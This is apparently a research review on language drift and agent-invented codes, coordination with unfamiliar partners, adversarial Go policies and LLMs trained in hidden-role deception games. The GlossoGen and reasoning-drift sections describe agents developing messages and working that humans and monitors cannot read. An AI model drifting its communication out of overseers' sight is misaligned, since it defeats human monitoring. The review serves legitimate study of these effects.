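In the naming game, agents pick a word from a list, but agents that write their own messages can change the language much more. They can drop grammar, give old words new meanings or replace whole sentences with codes. Researchers call this language drift. As its language drifts, an agent can get better at communicating with its training partner but become harder for everyone else to understand.

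### Why the reward doesn't protect the wording

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes the simplest case, a game between a sender and a receiver. The sender sees a situation o and sends a message m = s(o). The receiver reads the message and takes an action a = r(m). Both get the same reward, R(o, a), which depends on the message only through the action.

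Suppose the sender starts swapping its messages by some rule σ, such as exchanging "left" and "right", and the receiver learns to reverse the swap. The action is then

r(σ⁻¹(σ(s(o)))) = r(s(o)),

the same as before. The reward is also the same, so training does nothing to undo the change.

If a sender swaps "left" and "right", it loses reward, because a frozen receiver can't learn to reverse the swap. But freezing the receiver preserves only the distinctions that affect its actions. If the receiver treats "is cat?" and "is it a cat?" alike, the sender can use either.

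Messages can drift from human language because training doesn't penalize it, but the drift also needs a cause. One is a chance difference in usage that training then strengthens, as with the lamp in the Cat and Dog game. Another is a penalty on long messages, which consistently favours shorter ones.

Lu and colleagues collect examples of drift from earlier experiments. One agent shortened "is it a cat?" to "is cat?". Another used "an old teaching" to mean "an old man". Agents in a third experiment agreed on a deal and then carried out a different trade. The second example would be hardest to detect from the messages alone, because the phrase is still ordinary English.

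### Early experiments with negotiators and translators

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, encountered this drift while training agents to negotiate. They collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided books, hats and balls without seeing how much each item was worth to the other. They trained a small network to imitate these conversations, then used reinforcement learning to improve its bargaining. When they updated both negotiators, the messages moved away from human language. They therefore froze one negotiator and trained the other with one update on the human conversations after every four reinforcement updates.

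The wording then stayed fairly close to the human data. Lewis and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the words people wrote, and found that it rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. The agent's average score against the frozen partner rose from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10, but its score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3, and the share of its negotiations with people that ended in agreement fell from 76.5% to 67.3%. Unclear wording could explain the drop in agreements, but an agent that bargains harder will also reach fewer deals. Lewis and colleagues suggest that perplexity, too, may have risen because the agent made different strategic choices about what to say.

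Lu and colleagues measured task success and wording separately in a toy game. The sender describes an object with five properties, using one word for each, and the receiver reconstructs the object. The researchers first taught both agents part of a fixed language of 25 words, then let them train together. The task score was the share of properties the receiver got right, and the language score was the share of the sender's words that matched the fixed language. Both scores began at about 65% and rose during ordinary joint training, but the task score ended higher, so the receiver was interpreting some wrong words correctly. Agents that started from random weights, without being taught any of the fixed language, ended with a language score near zero.

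The same can happen with real sentences. In a game that Lu and colleagues took from earlier work, one agent translates French into English and the other translates that English into German. Success depends on the German translation, so the second agent can learn to produce correct German from faulty English.

### Drift in a single model's reasoning

Those experiments used small networks, some of which had learned language from a few thousand conversations. Current language models were trained on far more human text, but their wording can still drift. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, October 2026) gives an example of the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge.

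Sullivan and Koller studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Developers often train these models with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. This training resembles self-play, although there is no partner, because the same network writes the working and then uses it to produce the answer.

They define drift by comparing the model π with P, the distribution of what people would write in response to a problem x:

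LD(π) = E[D_KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))].

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it becomes large if the model gives a very low probability to something people often write. Sullivan and Koller proved three results about this quantity:

- Training that rewards only the final answer allows unlimited drift, because the working can change freely as long as the answers don't get worse.
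- Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce a fixed set of texts, allows drift only up to a fixed limit. Beyond that limit, the model would fit those texts worse than it did at the start.
- Any limit on drift also limits the reward. For each limit, there is a looser one under which some model would earn more.

The drift measure in the third result can be high, even infinite, for a model that writes only ordinary English, so the result doesn't show that the best-performing models must become unreadable. Suppose people word a solution in two equally common ways, and a model uses the first 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Its drift is 1.6. If it uses the second only once in 10,000 times, its drift is 3.9, and if it never uses it, its drift is infinite. The proof likewise relies on the best model always giving the same answer where people's answers vary.

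Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this proof can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model wrote the same flawed working as people on a hard problem but then gave the right answer, the words in the working must have changed meaning. A model could also solve the problem with clear, correct working that people rarely think of, which would count as drift but still be easy to read.

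To measure readability more directly, they trained three small models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen), each with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, on school maths problems, with five runs per training method. They then cut the models' working short at different points and asked other small models to guess the answer from what was left, without seeing the question. The guesses were less accurate for Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement than for those trained on written solutions. For Qwen there was almost no difference.

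Sullivan and Koller attribute drift to a model having to discover new behaviour. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn. This explanation is plausible, but the contrast depends on one model, Qwen, which may differ from the others in other ways. The experiment also compares two kinds of training with each other, so it doesn't show how far reinforcement learning moved each model from its starting point.

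In a second test, models from separate runs read each other's working. Reinforcement-trained Llama and Gemma models did worse at this than their supervised counterparts, even though all runs of a model had the same starting weights and problems. Like the Hanabi agents, they had developed different habits in different runs.

### GlossoGen: codes that agents invent under time pressure

GlossoGen is a platform for studying how groups of language models change the way they communicate. Its first results appeared in September (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, *GlossoGen*, 2026). In the main task, a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru, which emits sounds and colours, has fallen dangerously ill on Earth (Schmidt Sciences, *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages*, 2026). One agent plays a stranger who is with the patient but knows nothing about Veyru medicine, and another plays an expert doctor on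 the phone. The stranger has to report the symptoms and the effects of each treatment, and the doctor has to give instructions. The patient gets worse while they talk, so shorter messages help.

Agents also developed a code in another of the platform's tasks, a spot-the-difference game. In such games, each player usually sees one of two similar scenes, and the players describe what they see to find the differences.

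The agents began in plain English. Nobody told them to encode their messages, and they had no need to hide anything. The news report *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) describes one experiment in which an instruction shrank over several rounds from a full English sentence to "@D8fB". The other agent understood it and acted on it.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues identified three conditions that a new code needed:

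- The task had to put pressure on the agents to communicate efficiently.
- The agents needed a "postmortem" between rounds, in which they could discuss what had happened and agree on conventions.
- The agents had to run on the most capable current models.

The postmortem distinguishes these codes from the drift in the earlier experiments. A negotiator that drifts during training never decides to change its wording, whereas these agents could propose an abbreviation and agree on it. If they do so in plain English, anyone monitoring them might be able to use the record of their discussion as a dictionary.

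*From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that agents need somewhere to work out their conventions. Two copies of GPT-5.4 mini, with fixed weights, played 200 rounds of a game in which one agent used only meaningless letters to tell the other which of four objects to pick. Both could see their last 20 rounds. With 25 possible messages, the pair reached 87% accuracy when each agent also kept a private notebook that it rewrote after every round. Guessing would give 25%. Without notebooks, accuracy was highest with a moderate number of possible messages and fell as the number grew.

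Developers sometimes want agents to use their own codes. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, agents invent compact notations for reasoning, and the method keeps those that give correct answers with less text. Human readability isn't a criterion, because the aim is to make reasoning faster and cheaper.

### A new language or compressed English

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that agents developed codes that people couldn't understand. The codes were compositional, which means that the meaning of a message depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. They were also morphologically productive, so agents could build new words from existing pieces. A message such as "@D8fB" could be a heavily abbreviated English sentence, in which each character stands for a word or number that the agents used earlier, but a list of abbreviations wouldn't need this much structure.

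This shows that the codes were systematic, but not where they came from. A shorthand for English can also be compositional, because it inherits the structure of the sentences it shortens, and it can be incomprehensible to people who haven't learned it. One test would be to give people a list of abbreviations for English words. If they could then expand new messages into English sentences, the code would be compressed English. If they also needed to learn a new grammar, "language" would be the better description.

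Talebirad and colleagues' game avoids this ambiguity because its letters had no English meaning to begin with. But its codes were less like a language. Agents without notebooks reused the same message for several objects, and the receiver worked out which one was meant from the four on offer. When a public table recorded which messages had worked, accuracy reached 83% in the last 50 rounds, but similar objects didn't get similar messages. As Talebirad and colleagues note, the objects also came with familiar features such as "red" and "small", so the agents were inventing signals for existing concepts.

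Whether a newcomer can learn the code matters more for social competence. In GlossoGen, new agents actively learned an existing code just by taking part in conversations that used it. Models too weak to invent a code could still learn one. *Searching for Structure* (2024), an earlier experiment with language models, found that artificial languages became easier to learn as one generation of agents passed them to the next.

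These codes are therefore easier for newcomers to learn than the hints of Hanabi agents trained by self-play, whose fixed policies can't learn what a new partner's hints mean. A newcomer still needs time with the group, so this isn't zero-shot coordination. The newcomers were also language models. To find out whether people find the codes harder to learn than language models do, researchers would have to give them the same exposure.

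### How imitation produces a shared code

An agent can also succeed with many partners without sharing a language with them. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) shows this with small networks that started without any human language. In each interaction, two agents from a group of ten see the same set of pictures or colours. The speaker uses one of 100 meaningless symbols to name an item in the set, and the listener has to pick out that item. Both agents then update their weights.

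The agents are bidirectional, meaning that each one both speaks and listens, using the same internal representations for both. The listener minimises

L = L_pred + β · L_imit.

The first term is small if the listener confidently picked the right item. The second is small if the listener, speaking in the same situation, would have used the symbol it heard. The weight β sets how much imitation counts.

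The researchers measured success and conventionality, which is the probability that two agents would use the same symbol for the same scene. The table compares results for β = 0 and β = 0.2 after 2 million interactions, averaged over ten runs.

| Material | Success without imitation | Success with imitation | Conventionality without imitation | Conventionality with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
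| Colours | 99.5% | 99.1% | 76.5% | 93.2% |
| Everyday objects in photographs | 99.1% | 99.6% | 53.8% | 94.1% |
| Celebrity faces | 98.6% | 97.4% | 68.4% | 82.7% |
| Everyday scenes | 97.9% | 96.5% | 66.5% | 81.9% |

With faces, imitation lowered success by 1.2 percentage points and raised conventionality by 14.3. It also roughly halved the agents' working vocabulary, with 36 symbols making up 95% of what they said, compared with 77 without imitation.

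Giving each agent both roles mattered even more. When half of the agents only spoke and the other half only listened, success with faces was 88.5% but conventionality was 13.8%. The speakers had no chance to pick up anyone else's usage, so each had its own code, and the listeners learned all five. Adding imitation to this arrangement raised conventionality only to 18.9%.

Conventionality made little difference to existing members, who could succeed either way, but it helped newcomers. In the colour game, Toquebiau and colleagues trained groups of 100 agents to 95% success and then added a new listener. On average, the listener needed about 10,000 interactions to reach the same level if the group had trained without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 if it had trained with β = 1.

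A code that is conventional in this sense is shared by the group but may have little to do with human language. In the game with faces, one symbol was associated with the combination of smiling, youth and blond hair, which English has no single word for. Imitation also can't be expected to make separate groups agree on a code, since agents copy members of their own group.

### What the remedies cost

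A drawback of freezing the partner, as Lewis and colleagues did, is that the agent can exploit that partner's quirks. This could explain why the agent's score rose against the frozen negotiator but fell against people.

A more flexible remedy is a penalty for leaving the original model π₀, which the agent pays as part of its objective:

E[R(o, a)] − β · D_KL(π(· | o) ‖ π₀(· | o)).

Here β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the agent always sends a code that the original model would have produced one time in a million. The penalty is β · ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. If the code gains 1 point of reward by saving time, it is worth using only when β is below about 0.07. But the penalty is the same for a clear English sentence that the original model would have written just as rarely. A β high enough to prevent codes can therefore also prevent the agent from learning a better strategy.

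The comparison must also take the situation into account. If the penalty measures only whether a message is fluent English, agents could still use "an old teaching" to mean "an old man". Comparing the message with the original model's description of the same man would penalize this.

Sullivan and Koller cite the example of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its working. A penalty for mixing languages made the text more readable but lowered performance. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) lists two related measures: freezing some of the model's layers, and low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Both limit how much training can change the model, so they can also limit what it learns about the task.

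Another approach trains agents on both the task and a fixed set of human texts, either by alternating between them or by adding the two objectives together. Lu and colleagues point out that this approach depends heavily on the texts, which may be few, full of errors or only loosely related to the task.

Their own remedy, seeded iterated learning, has the model relearn its language periodically without returning to human data:

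1. Copy the current agent, the "student", to make a "teacher".
2. Train the teacher with its partner for a short time to improve its task score. In the toy game, this took 1,000 steps.
3. Have the teacher write messages for many situations.
4. Train the student to imitate those messages, but only for a limited number of steps (400 in the toy game).
5. Let the receiver adapt to the new student, then repeat.

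The method works mainly because the fourth step limits the student's training time. A student with little time learns regular patterns more easily than exceptions, so it tends to keep the structure of the language and lose the teacher's recent quirks. In the toy game, the method achieved higher task and language scores than either ordinary joint training or adding human-style data. But it favours language that is easy to learn, whether or not it is human, so a regular new code could also survive.

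In a follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) report that training on the task and human data together can collapse at a late stage, while seeded iterated learning leaves the model with a worse fit to human text. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems, but this requires the human data again.

Developers can also tie words to what they describe. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Toquebiau and colleagues in which agents learned to produce and interpret human-defined descriptions of their own observations. These agents worked better with new partners and with people than did agents that had invented their own signals. This method directly addresses changes of meaning, but someone has to supply descriptions for every kind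 of situation the agents will encounter.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing what agents' terms mean instead of trying to preserve their meanings. Agents label the same events, and the protocol certifies only the terms they rarely disagree on. They then base decisions only on certified terms, and repeat the test periodically in case meanings have shifted. This reduced disagreement by 72–96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. However, agents can't use terms that fail the test, and a term can pass even if no person would understand it, because the test compares the agents only with each other.

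## Tests that swap in unfamiliar AI partners

In a meeting game, two agents move around a plane with four landmarks and score 2 points if they end up at the same landmark, whichever one it is. Teiletche and colleagues trained self-play agents for this game in groups of four, each agent in a separate run, and recorded where each one met its own copy. In one group, agent 1 always met its copy in the west, agents 2 and 4 in the south, and agent 3 in the north.

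The cross-play test pairs every agent with every other. If each agent goes to its usual landmark whoever its partner is, the scores are:

| | Agent 1 (west) | Agent 2 (south) | Agent 3 (north) | Agent 4 (south) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 2** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Agent 3** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 4** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The agents average 2 points with their own copies, on the diagonal, and 0.33 in the other twelve entries. In another group, three agents always go west and the fourth does so 70% of the time. By the same reasoning, that group averages 2 points on the diagonal and 1.7 elsewhere. It scores higher off the diagonal because its agents happen to share a habit. They are no better at dealing with others, and the three that always go west would never meet a partner that always goes north.

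A few bad training runs can also distort the average. Hu and colleagues tested twelve Hanabi agents per training method, three from each of four network designs with different random starts, and had every pair play 10,000 games. One method averaged 17.65 points in cross-play, but 21.09 without its worst agent. Wolski and colleagues found three weak agents among the eight they trained with one implementation. If each of the eight were paired with every other, 18 of the 28 pairs would include at least one of those three.

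The 28 results also aren't independent, because each agent appears in seven of them. Wolski and colleagues therefore used each agent in only one pairing per implementation when they estimated margins of error. They also discarded half of their 22 implementations because the agents scored poorly even with their own copies and so would do badly with anyone.

### Hanabi scores with different kinds of partner

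A Hanabi team starts with eight hint tokens and three lives. Giving a hint uses a token, discarding a card recovers one, and playing a card out of order loses a life. A team that loses all three lives normally scores 0. Hints are scarce, so partners do better if each hint conveys more than its literal meaning.

Programs get nearly perfect scores when they play the game with copies of themselves. Dizdarević and colleagues cite an average of 24.61 out of 25 for SPARTA, a program that searches through possible moves during play. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) measured the same average for SPARTA and 24.62 for its own search method.

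SPARTA's score of 24.61 and the cross-play score of 2.52 that Hu and colleagues reported come from different agents. According to *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020), SPARTA reached its score by adding search to a policy trained with a method called SAD. The agents that averaged 2.52 used SAD without search. An earlier agent scored over 20 with itself but close to zero with separately trained copies, so the drop isn't unique to SAD.

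In their later work on off-belief learning, Hu and colleagues added partners trained by other methods. One bot mostly hinted at numbers to get cards played, and another mostly hinted at colours. A third imitated how people had played in online games.

| Training method | Own copy | Another run | Number-hint bot | Colour-hint bot | Imitator of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
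| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, four rounds | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Other-Play, which relabels the colours at random during training, almost passes the standard test, with 21.77 points across runs. But its runs consistently settled on number hints, which shuffling the colours doesn't affect. The number-hint bot came from one of these runs. Other-Play's agents averaged only 4.05 points with the colour-hint bot.

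Dizdarević and colleagues found a similar pattern with their stronger human proxies. Off-belief learning averaged 21.04 points, Other-Play 13.91 and ordinary self-play 10.16. Other-Play did fairly well in at least half of its games, with a median score of 19, but the lower half averaged below 9.

### Swapping one player in Diplomacy

DORA, the self-play program that later did badly in a Diplomacy tournament with people, had already shown the same weakness when playing with other programs. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained one version without any human data for a two-player game between France and Austria. It averaged 87% of the points in 26 games against top players of this variant, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck.

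The researchers trained another version for the full seven-player game. When seven copies of one program play each other, each averages 14.3% of the points regardless of skill, so a self-play score can't measure how well the program plays. They instead placed one copy of a program among six copies of another. A player's score depended on the square of the number of supply centres, or key territories, it held.

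| Single player | Six other players | Single player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started program | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started program | 2.2% |

When one DORA agent played against six copies of SearchBot, which learned from human games, it scored slightly below an even share of one seventh, or about 14.3%. A single SearchBot among DORA agents scored almost nothing. Against six copies of DipNet, an older program also trained on human games, DORA scored 22.8%. Overall, DORA was about average among programs that play somewhat like people.

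Two DORA runs each scored well below 14.3% when placed among copies of the other. Weaker play might explain SearchBot's results, but it can't explain these, because the two runs can't both be the weaker program. Incompatible habits are a better explanation. Players who ally against a third must match their orders exactly, with one attacking and the other supporting that same attack. A player who expects a different division of roles wastes its moves.

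The human-started program used networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play. It beat SearchBot easily, but it did as badly among DORA agents as DORA agents did among copies of it. The starting point seems to determine which equilibrium self-play reaches, and here that equilibrium matters more than how well a program plays within its own group.

### Weaknesses in zero-sum self-play

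The two-player version of DORA didn't need to coordinate, and an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed not to lose on average if the players alternate sides. Bakhtin and colleagues tested how close DORA was to such a strategy by freezing it and training opponents solely to beat it. The best one won 90.5% of the time. Letting DORA search for additional moves during play reduced the opponent's win rate only to 85.8%. DORA was therefore far from an equilibrium, even though it beat top human players.

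Go programs have the same problem. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well in the ordinary sense. Its main trick was to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surround the ring and capture it. Self-play probably produces such positions too rarely for KataGo to learn to defend against the trick. Human experts learned it and used it to beat KataGo.

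*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three later defences: training on positions from the attack, repeated training against new adversaries, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations of the same attack.

These opponents searched for weaknesses, which an ordinary partner wouldn't do. The results against them still show that an agent that is excellent in the situations it usually meets can be poor in others, whether or not conventions matter.

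### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions

A low cross-play score may come from unfamiliar situations instead of clashing conventions, as in the Button Game that Gessler and colleagues devised. It may also come from training that went badly.

Their Overcooked experiment separated the effect of situations from the effect of conventions. Agents practised with copies of themselves, starting from situations that arose in games that paired agents from different training runs. The researchers saved every tenth state of those games and collected new states ten times during training, without increasing the total amount of practice. One limitation is that the saved states may contain traces of other agents' habits, such as plates left on a particular counter.

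Cross-play scores rose from 138 to 193 in the Forced Coordination kitchen and from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring, they rose by 102 points, from 96 to 198, but the gap between self-play and cross-play scores shrank by only 47 points because the self-play score also rose, from 214 to 269.

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is a poor test of coordination, since much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar situations. That criticism affects studies that relied on the game alone. The failures still matter, because a person can also leave plates in unexpected places.

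Practice from varied situations helped much less in most of the new kitchens, where only one cook can see the recipe. In one kitchen, where cooks can infer the recipe from the ingredients their partner uses, it raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112. In another, where cooks could give up points to reveal the recipe, the score fell from −12 to −16. Scores can be negative because a wrong dish loses points.

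Earlier methods averaged at most 23 points with new partners in the two kitchens where partners must agree on a signal during the game. In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues showed that more capable language models were enough to improve on this, without the new training algorithms that Gessler and colleagues had expected would be needed. Policies that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote as code averaged 172 and 218 points in these kitchens when paired with policies from its other runs. These programs can store what happened earlier in a game and use it to settle on a signal.

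Chirra and colleagues report that programs written by different model families work together. This matters because runs of the same model may share preferences that make their programs easier to combine. GPT-6 Astra's programs outperformed every earlier method, and it seems unlikely that the model had memorised solutions, since it couldn't correctly name any of the six kitchens.

### Training with more varied partners

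PopGen, which Teiletche and colleagues presented in October 2026, is meant to prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners by training it with varied, fixed partners that a language model wrote as code. The language model describes many styles of play, then selects the best descriptions and turns each one into a program. Another model reviews recorded games to check whether the program follows its description, and an adviser suggests corrections. On average, the programs followed their descriptions in 66% of the recorded games.

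The researchers wrote four test partners for each of four games, without using a language model, and kept them out of training. PopGen agents had the highest average score in all four games and did best with 14 of the 16 partners. But in Overcooked, their lead over CoMeDi depended on one partner. CoMeDi builds a population of agents that play well with copies of themselves but poorly with each other.

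| Overcooked test partner | PopGen agent | CoMeDi agent |
|---|---|---|
| Loads onions and starts the pot | 341 | 81 |
| Only loads onions | 36 | 11 |
| Only fetches dishes and serves | 53 | 141 |
| Waits for the soup, then serves | 53 | 112 |
| **Average** | **121** | **86** |

Without the partner in the first row, PopGen would average 47 and CoMeDi 88. The ranking depends on which partners the researchers wrote, and nobody knows how often people play like each of them. Results also varied widely between PopGen runs.

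Even so, variety seems to matter. Teiletche and colleagues trained Overcooked agents with eight partners and varied the number of different styles among them. With only one or two styles, every agent failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the average score with the worst partner rose sharply, reaching 39 in the best case. The agents could also switch roles, fetching onions when their partner served and serving when their partner fetched onions.

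With their own training partners, CoMeDi agents scored 313 and PopGen agents 212. Both scored lower with the unfamiliar test partners, where PopGen agents did better than CoMeDi agents. Part of each drop may be due to the test partners' limited skills rather than their unfamiliarity. Teiletche and colleagues have not tested PopGen with people and say that a human study is still needed.

### Partners with human reaction times

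In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) vary partners by giving them human physical limits. Their game, published in October, is a modified Lunar Lander in which one player controls the main engine, the other controls the side thrusters, and neither can land the craft alone.

The partners act on information that is on average 80 to 110 milliseconds old, take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a control, and then pause for 120 to 150 milliseconds. They also don't register small changes in speed or tilt. Each of the 45 partners has its own limits and learns to fly alone. The researchers then freeze the partners and train an agent to work the main engine while the partners steer.

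They compared this agent with others trained by population-based training, by fictitious co-play, or with a co-learning partner. All the test partners below were new to the agents, except one in the co-learning group.

| How the agent trained | Score with partners made by the same method | Score with partners made by the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Partners with human limits | 203.4 | 266.6 |
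| Population-based training | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| Co-learning partner | 242.7 | 222.7 |

Only the agent trained with limited partners scored higher when it moved to partners made by other methods. But all four agents did worst with the limited partners, so moving from them to easier partners would tend to raise any agent's score. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge this and also compare agents on identical sets of partners. In that comparison, their agent scored within 5 points of the best existing methods, population-based training and fictitious co-play, and the differences could be due to chance.

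The researchers also tested whether the partners resemble people by comparing 22 features of play between limited agents, unlimited agents and twenty people who played the game alone. On a combined measure, the limited agents differed from the people by 4.12 and the unlimited agents by 7.41, while two halves of the human group typically differed by 1.19. The limits made the length of the agents' side-thruster presses much closer to people's, but not their response to tilt. People took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, limited agents took 131 and unlimited agents took 146.

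No person has yet played alongside the trained agents. The game also mainly tests timing and control, so playing it well with people wouldn't show that an agent can learn human signals.

### From AI partners to people

Two agents that both follow a convention people share should coordinate with each other as well as with people. If agents from separate training runs clash over conventions, at least one of them doesn't follow the human convention, so a developer can't rely on the agents' training method to produce agents that do.

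A low cross-play score is a good reason to reject a method for use with strangers, but it doesn't prove that every agent the method produces will fail with people. A person who adapts quickly might do well with each of two agents that can't work with each other. Two agents can also fail together because they create situations that a human partner never would.

A high score rules out much less, because a training method can give all its agents the same habit. Chirra and colleagues report that Hanabi agents trained with a large bonus for unpredictability averaged 24.43 points when paired across training runs. The agents averaged only 11.64 and 4.41 with two kinds of bot that play by human conventions. Testing with more runs of the same method wouldn't have revealed the problem. Testing with partners from other methods might, but only if some of them happen to play as people do.

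In one version of Yokai, another cooperative card game, policies from separate Claude Fable 5.1 runs averaged 6.9 points together, while pairs of people averaged 5.7 in 25 games. Even so, a policy paired with a person could score lower than either kind of pair.

Information about people can supply what cross-play leaves out. Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents a written description of conventions that Hanabi players use. When paired with a bot that follows those conventions, the resulting policies did better than earlier methods. They scored lower than the strongest methods when paired with copies of themselves or with policies from other training runs.

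Simmons and colleagues plan to test how well cross-play predicts results with people by having 100 people play Lunar Lander alone and with all four types of agent. They will then compare the resulting ranking of the agents with the one from cross-play.

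## Language models trained in games and tested on new opponents and new games

A language model starts with the meanings it learned from human text, unlike a Hanabi agent, whose hints get their meanings by chance. Any other language model or person will understand the message "vote for Kathleen", so the players don't need to invent a code. The model's training text also includes many accounts of how people bargain, accuse one another and keep secrets, which could steer it towards conventions that people already use.

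Reward can still move a model away from human norms. Models rewarded for their own score, for example, became greedy in social dilemmas. An agent that speaks perfect English may also depend on the weaknesses of the opponents it trained against. So researchers have begun to test trained language models against new opponents and in new games.

### Training one player in a team

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most detailed test. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion weights, on three hidden-role games and tested it on three others. In each game, four to six players talk and vote, and the majority tries to find out who secretly belongs to the other side.

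| Game | Used for | Hidden side | How the hidden side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolves | Training | Two werewolves, who kill a player each night | They equal or outnumber the villagers |
| Undercover | Training | Two players whose secret word differs slightly from the others' | One of them is among the last two players |
| Insider | Training | One player who secretly knows the word the group has to guess | The group guesses the word but votes for someone else |
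| Spyfall | Testing | One spy, who doesn't know the location the others share | The spy is among the last two players |
| Resistance | Testing | Two spies, who can secretly sabotage missions | Three missions fail, or the players reject five teams in a row |
| Chameleon | Testing | One player who doesn't know the secret word | The group accuses someone else, or the caught player names the word |

The reward depended on who won under the rules, with a penalty for malformed output, so no model had to judge the conversation. The model first learned to imitate turns from 292 games that GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o or Gemma-3-27B had won. It then trained by reinforcement learning as one player in the game. Its teammates were frozen copies of the imitation-trained model, and a frozen Gemma-3-27B, which was much stronger at the start, played the other side.

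For each update, the players went through 36 starting positions eight times each. The model's advantage in one playthrough is

A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

where R is the reward, and the mean and standard deviation come from the eight playthroughs of that position. If the model's team wins six of the eight, each win counts for 0.58 and each loss for −1.73. If it wins all eight, it learns nothing from that position. Every turn the model took in a playthrough gets the same value, so training also discourages a good speech in a lost game.

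The table shows how often Qwen3-4B then beat Gemma-3-27B, with 360 games behind each figure.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Wins in the three training games | Wins in the three held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Untrained, with strategy advice written by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |

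Imitation helped only in the games it covered, while reinforcement learning also helped in the others. However, *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), published a month earlier, reports that rewarding only wins and losses doesn't reliably teach social deduction, because the final result is a rare and noisy signal. Replaying each position eight times may have removed enough of that noise for reinforcement learning to work in the experiments by He and colleagues.

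The gain on held-out games is less certain than the gain on training games. He and colleagues reported the version from step 180 because it did best on the held-out games, which biases the 54.4% score upward. When they repeated the run, the model reached 81.4% on the training games, but its held-out score peaked at 51.4% after 60 steps and fell to 38.1% by step 180, slightly below its starting score. They also trained ten models with a version of the method that uses less compute. At step 240, these averaged 75.0% on the training games and 45.8% on the held-out games. All ten did better on held-out games than the imitation-trained model, so some of the improvement is real, but 6 points is a safer estimate of it than 15.

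### Finding hidden players and hiding from them

He et al. also tested the model against Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in training. The next table combines the results from all six games, with separate results for the hidden players and for the majority, who have to find them.

| Task | Opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Gemma-3-27B (training opponent) | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
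| Finding | Qwen3.8-27B (new) | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hiding | Gemma-3-27B (training opponent) | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hiding | Qwen3.8-27B (new) | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Reinforcement learning made the model about 16 points better at finding hidden players, whichever opponent was hiding. It made the model 22 points better at hiding from Gemma but no better at hiding from Qwen3.8. Each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the model may have improved slightly against Qwen3.8, but not by 22 points. Imitation, which used games from several strong players against nine different opponents, had improved hiding from both.

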